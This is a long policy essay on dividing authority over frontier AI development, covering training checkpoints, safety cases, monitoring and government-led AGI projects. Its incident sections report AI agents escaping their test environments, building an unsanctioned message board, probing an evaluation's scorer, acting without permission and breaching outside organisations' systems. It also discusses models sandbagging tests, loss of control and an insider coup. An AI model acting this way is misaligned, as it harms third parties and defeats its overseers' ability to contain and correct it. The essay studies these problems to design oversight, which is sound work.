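# Dividing authority over dangerous AI development by phase and by activity

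## What is being divided, and between whom

Authority over AI is divided when different bodies control different parts of an AI system's development and use. One body may train the system, another may test it, and another may decide whether anyone outside the developer can have access to it. States have divided authority over other dangerous technologies for decades. In the United States, a civilian department makes nuclear warheads, and the armed forces hold them and would deliver them. The question of how to divide authority now arises for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Private companies build them, government centres test some of them, and armed forces have begun to use them.

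### The life of a frontier model

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own the chips and others rent them, so two firms may already share physical control at this stage. Pre-training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

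The cost of training keeps the number of developers small. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, and estimates that regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies. He adds that this depends on computing power remaining the main driver of progress.

Next, post-training shapes the model's behaviour and skills through further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so an outside tester who gets the model once may see a version that is still changing. That version may also deliberately differ from the one customers will get, because developers often give government testers a model with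 its safeguards reduced or removed so that they can find out what it can do without them.

The developer then adds filters, tools and an interface, and deploys the model. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the model, such as for research, before or without releasing it. Release means making the model available to outsiders, whether a few chosen partners or the public. Most companies release a model by letting customers send requests to the company's own computers, but some publish the weights for anyone to download. After release, civilian firms and military suppliers build products on the model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points to partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies to develop military applications of frontier models.

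When a developer sells access to a model, either the developer or the buyer can end the arrangement. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk because the company had refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* recounts that President Trump and his defence secretary also outlined a six-month phase-out of government use of Anthropic's tools. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

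A catastrophe can start before a model is released. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists several ways this could happen. A thief could steal the weights of a model in internal deployment, or its own developers could misuse it. A sufficiently powerful model might escape human control before its training is complete. Outsiders also see least of what happens before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out internally deployed systems as a gap in what the public and policymakers know.

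### Eight kinds of authority

At each stage there are several different powers that someone might hold, and words like "control" and "oversight" tend to blur them. It is worth keeping eight apart:

- paying for the work, or refusing to;
- carrying it out;
- setting standards, which means laying down what counts as safe enough;
- testing, either against a standard or simply to find out what a model can do;
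- permitting, where work may not go on until the permitting body agrees;
- holding the weights, a form of custody (physical or technical possession of a dangerous item, as distinct from the right to order its use);
- ordering use, which means deciding what task the model will do and for whom;
- halting work or use that is already under way.

Permitting and halting put the burden on different people, though they look alike. Work that needs a permit stops if the permitting body does nothing, whereas work that a body can only halt carries on until that body notices a problem and acts.

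The US government's civilian testing centre shows how far the power to test can exist without the other powers. It sits in the Commerce Department and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because the administration replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with other developers, and said it had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. But the agreements are voluntary, and the centre described their result as "voluntary product improvements". As announced, they do not let the centre refuse a release or halt a training run. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing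 Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that administration officials had also told the centre to stop publishing its assessments.

In car safety, by contrast, one agency both tests and sets standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out.

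It is harder to tell who gives permission. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported in July that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other bodies could have the newest models. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had made that choice themselves, through restricted programmes for their cybersecurity models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) nonetheless describes the arrangement as licensing. Its formal basis is Executive Order 14409, under which the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the White House had not released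 the text. Judging such an arrangement requires asking who can stop a release in practice, whatever officials call it.

### The actors

Companies hold most of the eight powers. They pay for the training, carry it out, keep the weights and can stop when they choose. Nuclear weapons clearly differ in this respect, because governments developed them. Companies also write many of their own standards. In September 2026 six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. At a meeting on 3 December, each signatory agreed to form an internal team and hire its own external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

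The civilian agencies that matter most here are testing centres such as CAISSI and its British counterpart, and they are small. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British centre's budget, and in November it had no permanent head. It also answers to more than one office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news website The Information that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to run the centre with him.

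Military and intelligence agencies use AI and increasingly judge its risks. The Defense Department buys and uses models, and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency within it, has expertise in codes and computer intrusion that few civilian bodies can match. The line between civilian and military authority isn't always clear. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, its four leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. They report directly to the president and his chief of staff.

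Legislatures can create an agency, fund it and give it powers that a later administration can't simply cancel. In May 2026, CAISI had no such basis in law. Members of Congress had drafted bills to provide one, but none had passed. Legislatures also divide authority among their own committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a single select panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions. Courts have a narrower role because they can act only when someone brings a case. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a federal judge described the department's designation of the company as "Orwellian".

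International bodies so far mostly share information, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Belfield describes a network through which national AI safety institutes cooperate, and proposes that it grow into an International AI Agency on that model.

### Dividing by phase, dividing by activity, or not dividing

In a division by phase, different bodies hold authority at successive stages, such as training, testing and use. A handover takes place between stages, when authority, custody or information passes from one body to another. There may also be a checkpoint, where work must stop until a named body permits it to continue. Belfield sketches a system with two checkpoints, in which a regulator might have to approve a large training run before it begins and, based on independent tests, approve the deployment of a high-risk model.

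In a division by activity, different bodies hold authority over different kinds of work or hazard, whatever the stage. A small example is the joint statement that the NSA, the National Cyber Director's office and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA issued on 2 December 2026 about AI companies' discoveries of weaknesses in cryptography. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the three had assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat. Their concern was cryptography, and it would have been much the same whether the models responsible were still in the laboratory or already on sale. One can also split activities by function. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish rule-making, monitoring and enforcement, and ask which of these existing institutions could take on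 and which need an international body.

Dividing authority by phase depends on the first body passing everything it learned about the model to the second. Dividing it by activity depends on clear boundaries between hazards, but a capable general model can create hazards that cross them. If it can break into the computers of a pathogen laboratory, both the cyber agency and the biosecurity agency have a claim to the problem. Actual arrangements usually mix the two methods.

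The alternative is a single body in charge of everything. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a scenario in which the US government brings the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas) into one project under its direct control, without taking a position on whether it should. Even within this single project, she includes considerable division: a board with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models, an internal audit team, and a group that estimates the risks and is separate from the people who manage them.

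Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare a US national project with the present light-touch approach. They say a national project could impose safeguards centrally, and they rate its risk of misuse as low, compared with high for the light-touch approach. But they rate its risks of war and of a lasting bad regime as high, compared with medium for the light-touch approach. They consider the risk of losing control of the AI high under both. These ratings are their own judgement, and they favour a third course, an internationally coordinated halt.

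### The reasons for and against dividing

One reason to divide authority is to catch mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* update (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when any one of them fails. A single company can do this alone, but the argument for dividing authority is that different groups should control these safeguards, because people who overlooked a flaw while building a model are likely to overlook it again while testing it. Hastings-Woodhouse's separate risk group applies the same idea within one organisation.

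The other reason to divide authority is to prevent concentration of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) draws on constitutional design, in which separation of powers and federalism divide authority to prevent tyranny. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how someone with primary control of a very advanced internal AI system might build hidden loyalties into it, use it to seize automated military systems, or develop weapons in secret, and so carry out a coup before anyone could organise against it. That person would need custody of the model, the right to direct it and freedom from inspection, and division is meant to keep any one person from having all three.

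Dividing authority can cause delay, however, because every handover takes time and every checkpoint can create a queue. David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, was among those who warned in June that overzealous testing, whoever ran it, could slow deployment and hinder innovation. People who fear a race towards dangerous systems may see delay as a benefit. Barnett and Scher, for example, list bureaucracy among the things that might make a national project less likely to race.

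When several bodies share a task, each can assume that another is handling the difficult part, leaving some hazards unaddressed. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn raised a version of this worry with the Associated Press, asking what government testing is for if the largest companies set up internal evaluations and hire outside evaluators. The companies can limit those outside evaluators' access or do without them. In early November, the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance with the September accord. Shared authority can also lead to duplicated work. In June, some officials complained that Trump's new executive order had directed a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

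## Marking out the phases and the points where permission is needed

Whoever divides authority over AI development must work out where in a model's life harm can begin, and set a checkpoint before then at which a body can permit or halt the work. A checkpoint at release, when outsiders first get access, can come too late. In 2026 several models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were still training or testing them.

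### Four checkpoints and a board vote

In 2025, before any of these incidents, Hastings-Woodhouse proposed four checkpoints for her government-run AGI project, none of them tied to public release:

- before pre-training, when the plans for the run are final but the run has not begun;
- after pre-training and before post-training;
- before internal deployment, which the board could approve for some purposes and refuse for others;
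- before each widening of the model's permissions, such as access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint the technical team must present the board with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Work continues only if a supermajority of the board votes for it. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new evaluation technique. The separate risk team would give the board its own estimate of how likely each bad outcome is to happen before the next checkpoint.

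If the team can't make its case, the project stops, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the model. Hastings-Woodhouse puts the burden of proof on the team because tests are unreliable. A model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, and a team that fears a rival will be tempted to accept an inconclusive result. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have a long history in other hazardous industries. As an example of the standard, Hastings-Woodhouse cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

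She wants the board to set comparable limits for AI, but admits that nobody has an established method for estimating the probabilities. She concedes that developers can't yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A government that wanted AGI quickly would find this hard to accept. The value of the checkpoints depends on whether the board could hold to its standard under that pressure.

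Danger can also appear between checkpoints, so Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. The employee would go to a single designated senior colleague, who holds the post in rotation and stays away from the model in case it has become good at manipulating people. The employee might have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis over the project.

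Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord that stops production. A saboteur could pull it too, but she suggests that requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit what a saboteur could do. Letting staff only request a pause might seem safer, but it works only if a dangerous model leaves enough time for someone to consider the request, and experts disagree about whether it would.

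She would confine the board as far as possible to technical safety, to avoid concentrating too much power in it. The board could order a halt, but other parts of government would decide whether to negotiate with a rival state afterwards. She admits that technical and strategic decisions can't be fully separated. Board members worried about a rival's progress could accept more risk without noticing. If the project wants to use a model for forecasting, the board can check how often the model makes things up, but whether it is wise to rely on the forecasts also depends on how adversaries would react to them. A designer who follows her advice still has to specify in advance who decides questions that are both technical and strategic.

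### Harm before release

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy, and counts training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI's rules put more weight on deployment. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company would not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework required safeguards during development as well, but only at the next level, "Critical". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases.

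The best-documented incident of 2026 involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the behaviour behind it began in training. On 8 May an agent, meaning a model that can use tools and act over many steps, received a task that required internet access, which it didn't have. It tried and failed to get access through an internal software server. From 12 May agents began leaving one another notes on that server, and the notes grew into a message board that OpenAI had not intended. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed.

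On 26 June agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop it. The agents' heavy use brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, added protections and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

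Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, and it connected that activity to the breach the next day.

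OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for material that would help with their tasks, including solutions. On either account, nobody had told them to attack anyone. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July. Evidence of what the company knew in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own report.

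A rule that gave government testers a model for 30 days before its release would have missed the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints would have done better, because her board would have demanded a safety case before post-training began. But the board would not have voted again until someone proposed internal deployment or wider permissions, and the July evaluations fell between those votes. Evaluation needs its own checkpoint because testers often work with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI's did here.

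Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic announced its findings after OpenAI's disclosure, and may also have started looking after it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes growing evidence that leading companies' models can carry out attacks when developers lower the models' safeguards.

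OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model built for long tasks, and then seeing failures that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. The company suspended access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, improved its monitoring and restored limited access. A checkpoint before internal deployment could not have used this evidence, because only internal deployment produced it. That favours approving a small trial first and requiring a new decision before wider use.

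On 20 September a model that OpenAI was still training gained limited access to the internet. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that an agent used this access to query a public chatbot. The harm was slight, but OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家.

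### Turning an alert into a stop

OpenAI did not stop its evaluations in response to the warnings in May and June. People saw the agents' behaviour and were technically able to end the run, but no rule required them to. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board.

Months earlier, two employees had told executives in emails seen by The New York Times that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. A company spokesman said that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. Hastings-Woodhouse's rule would have let employees stop a run instead of only reporting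 the problem. But they were complaining about a general practice, and an hour's pause would not have settled that. The dispute would soon have reached the people in charge, so it matters whether those people are also responsible for the release date.

In August OpenAI began requiring its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack. The expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Under the new rule, an unresolved alert of this kind should pause an evaluation like the one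 in June, which continued because nobody had decided to stop it.

OpenAI then replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is a long time to act, especially now that OpenAI can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. But the company ran the replay itself, on an incident it already understood. The September incident is better evidence because it was new. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, but the model had already reached the internet.

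### Why the phases run together

Developers return to post-training repeatedly, although a list of checkpoints suggests that a model passes through each phase only once. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and carried out tasks without asking permission. The company still hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later models from it. A board that votes only once, between pre-training and post-training, will have no say over these later rounds, so it should vote before each large new one.

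What a model learns in one phase can also affect its behavior in another. OpenAI trained its research model during the weeks when agents could use the unintended message board and reach the internet. In early July the company blocked the routes it had found, but agents running that model then set up a new message board by another method. Stopping an evaluation does not undo the training that came before it, so the developer may have to return to an earlier copy of the weights.

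Models also help to build their successors. A model in internal deployment may be writing code, producing training data or checking safeguards for a model still in training. OpenAI expects its models soon to do most of its security work, including defence against other models, and already uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of its training environments. A flaw in an approved model could therefore weaken the controls on its successor before the successor reaches a checkpoint. Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 杨 (2026) describes them in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model so that they can remove the effects of its output, which would partly address this problem.

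Speed makes this harder. Hastings-Woodhouse calculates that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it to keep up. She therefore wants the project to set a hard limit on how much its models may speed up research. In the extreme case, models would improve themselves with no human involvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that this isn't happening and that nobody should attempt it until it is safe. This position doesn't settle the more immediate question of how much of the work models may do while people still nominally direct it.

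Even without further training, a model that could only answer questions can pose different risks once staff connect it to email, company code or the open internet. Its original safety case covered only the earlier setting, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse has a checkpoint before each expansion of permissions. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its model reports if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase its risk. However, revising a report doesn't by itself stop anyone from connecting a new tool.

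### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, a week after a model it was training reached the internet, OpenAI called for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company doubted that developers could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

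Under the guidelines, a case has to cover three things: how training discourages bad behaviour, how the developer contains the model, and how it monitors the model's actions. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines, sets out the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply.
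3. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
5. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

The senior leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case and for any incidents in their performance reviews.

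Three individual vetoes are formally stricter than a supermajority vote, which can override a lone dissenter. But OpenAI's reviewers all work for the company that wants the model, while Hastings-Woodhouse's board would get its authority from Congress. thezvi objects that the reviewers are also all at the same level of management, and would add vetoes for the company's board and for technical staff. He also wants the company to record an attempted breach as an incident even when safeguards stop it. The failed attempt on 8 May supports this proposal, since it was the earliest warning OpenAI had.

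The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider system that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next phase. The company also now holds that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions to move a model forward, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Four independent groups began assessing models in training and internal use that month, which gives outsiders some view of the process, but OpenAI still decides whether its own models can proceed.

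A company that stops alone may lose ground to its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that on 1 December OpenAI suggested common capability thresholds, at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

### A working list of phases

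Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints and the incidents of 2026 suggest seven phases. A model may be in several phases at once and may return to any of them, so permission for one phase should not count as permission for another. For each phase, a designer needs to name someone who can stop the work while stopping it is still useful.

| Phase | Main hazard | Evidence available | Latest moment at which a stop still helps |
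|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a training run | The developer commits to a model that it can't contain | Results from earlier models, forecasts of capability, checks on security | Before the run starts, while there are no new weights to steal or misuse |
| Pre-training | Thieves take the weights, or dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly | Tests on partly trained versions at set increases in computing power | Before anyone copies the weights out or gives the model tools |
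| Each round of post-training | The model learns to break rules to complete tasks, or acts outside its test environment | Records of its actions, monitoring alerts, failed attempts to escape | Before it gets out; for bad habits, before the developer builds on the resulting weights |
| Evaluation | The model attacks real systems while testers have reduced its safeguards | Training records, checks on the test environment, live alerts | Before the model reaches outside systems; in OpenAI's replay of July, the first alert left over 30 hours |
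| Internal deployment | Staff misuse the model, thieves take it, or it damages company systems and its successor | Evaluation results and a small, closely watched trial | Before it can change security controls or its work enters another model's training |
| New tools or permissions | An old model gains new ways to cause harm | The existing safety case, plus tests with the new tool in a closed setting | Before staff switch on the connection |
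| Release | Outsiders misuse the model, or it causes harm in settings nobody tested | All earlier results, tests of the final safeguards, reports from early users | For weights that anyone can download, before publication; for a model on the developer's own computers, at any time, though only to prevent further harm |

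## Choosing a civilian, military or private body to build the system

How well a checkpoint restrains development depends partly on who is doing the work. A board that refuses a training run may face a company with investors to satisfy, or a general with orders from the president. Since 2024 several groups have proposed moving some frontier development from companies into government. Most were clearer about who should build the system than about who should test it, hold the weights or decide on its use.

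### Two calls for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in November 2024. The first, MeriTalk reported, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The original Manhattan Project was the secret, military-led effort that built the first atomic bombs. The commission's plan was more commercial. Leading AI companies would receive long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, and the Pentagon would make sure the project had priority.

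The commission did not say who would test the model or own its weights. "Acquiring" AGI could mean owning a copy of the model or only buying access that the company could later withdraw.

In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank concerned with technological rivalry with China, sent the incoming administration a more detailed plan, the *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. SCSP called for several "moonshot" programmes at once, arguing that AGI is not purely a matter of hardware and that the government could afford more than one attempt. The most concrete was a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington. A general would lead the project and the president's AI "czar" would oversee it, as in Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme to produce covid-19 vaccines.

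SCSP gave two reasons for choosing a military site: the government would have ready access to AGI applications, and the military could get permits and build quickly. Neither reason concerns safety, and SCSP did not assign anyone to test the system before use. It listed two matters to clarify later, the protection of model weights and "the nationalization issue", meaning the division of roles between government and companies. It isn't clear who would own a model that a company's engineers trained on the military's computers.

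SCSP was more definite about one use, proposing that the National Security Council prepare options for the president to destroy, disrupt or delay hostile AGI systems. A temporary steering committee of scientists and technologists would also report directly to the president. The plan therefore divides the work among several people but keeps them all under the president's authority.

### The Energy Department's Genesis Mission

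The government has since started a large AI programme of its own under civilian leadership, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* notes that the order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Its purpose is different, however. The Department of Energy (2025) described the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Tech Policy Press lists six priority fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

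*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register, makes the energy secretary responsible for building and operating a shared computing platform, which draws on the supercomputers of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The secretary may appoint a senior political official to run the mission day to day. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies.

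Genesis gives the Energy Department a reason to train scientific models, but it doesn't put the companies' general-purpose models under the department's control. The department may depend on those companies for computing power. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, claims that leading developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing to the mission. Genesis is best seen as evidence that a civilian department could host a large AI programme, though nobody has yet asked the department to build AGI.

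### AGI work in the Pentagon

Congress has taken up the military option through the annual defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the committee was to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any in existence, including AGI.

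The committee has no dedicated staff or budget and has to meet only once every three months (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. At the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had met the 1 April deadline for creating the committee.

Harrigan (2026), a congressman from North Carolina, proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" for the 2027 act in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would run war games, plan for emergencies and find ways to protect model weights from foreign states. The officer would also "assess the value" of a centralised, highly secure AGI project led by the department. The Pentagon would need further authority and money to build anything, because the amendment provides only for a study of the project.

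Harrigan's list of subjects for the study includes the project's chain of command, location, staffing, security and emergency plans, but not independent testing or outside oversight. A separate proposal, Foushee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, came closer to those subjects by asking for a review of catastrophic risks from the Pentagon's own development and use of advanced AI. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) includes a request to add threats from AGI to the chief AI officer's duties.

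The House passed its defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's draft.

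### Soft nationalisation

A government can also gain control of AI development without building anything itself. Some AI policy researchers call this "soft nationalisation". Companies keep building the models while the state acquires powers over the companies one at a time. It might begin by requiring reports on training runs and placing officials inside the companies. Later it might approve large training runs, decide who can buy access to the models, take seats on company boards or appoint executives.

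Each step has a precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at reactors, and in 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim describes golden shares, which advocates would use to give governments a veto over AI companies when public safety is at risk.

The researchers who developed the idea meant it as a forecast and did not endorse it. They doubted that the government would buy or seize the companies outright, because several are worth more than $1 trillion and have built their wider businesses around their AI laboratories. A takeover would also provoke a long legal fight, and the government could get most of what it wanted more cheaply through regulation and contracts. Events in 2026 fit this forecast fairly well, since the White House gained influence over who could use the newest models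 while companies still trained them and held the weights.

The gradual approach lets the government respond to problems as they arise. But if one agency gains power over training and another over customers, no one has to decide whether those powers are compatible. Several officials might also be able to delay a company's work without any of them being responsible for stopping it in an emergency.

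| Proposal | Who trains | Who tests | Who holds the weights | Who decides on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission, 2024 | Companies under government contracts | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| SCSP, 2025 | A project under a general; the companies' role is unsettled | Unspecified | Unsettled, though the computers would be on a military base | The president, for attacks on hostile AGI; otherwise unspecified |
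| Genesis Mission, 2025 | The Energy Department for its scientific models; companies for their own | No separate safety tester | The Energy Department for models on its platform; companies for their own | The energy secretary, with the science adviser coordinating |
| Harrigan, 2026 | The Pentagon, if it later went ahead | Unspecified | The Pentagon, by implication | A question for the study |
| Soft nationalisation | Companies | Companies and government agencies | Companies | Companies, within limits that the government tightens |

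### How the candidates compare

Companies have the clearest advantage in technical staff. Harrigan's amendment reflects this, since it would give the Pentagon a special hiring authority and send its AGI staff to leading AI companies and laboratories for at least 90 days at a time. The Energy Department has scientists and supercomputers, but experience running scientific simulations is different from experience training frontier models. Either department would probably have to recruit the companies' employees or pay the companies to do the work.

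Government has more experience than private companies in keeping secrets from foreign spies. Barnett and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI companies protected their algorithmic secrets poorly, and perhaps their model weights as well. Harrigan wants the Pentagon to consider borrowing the Energy Department's rules for nuclear secrets. A military base would help against thieves, but guards would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out through software in July 2026. A government builder would need to isolate and monitor its models just as a company does.

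A builder can keep a model's weights secure and still tell Congress what the model can do and what went wrong in testing. The Pentagon can classify that information, which makes it harder for legislators and outside scientists to learn about a failure. Secrecy may also fail to reassure rivals. Barnett and Scher expect a national project to alarm China, whereas work by private companies looks more like ordinary business.

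The state can compel companies to act, and no company has comparable power over its competitors. Barnett and Scher suggest that the government might bring companies into a national project using Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones. But the government can also use its legal powers to permit or halt training without doing the training itself.

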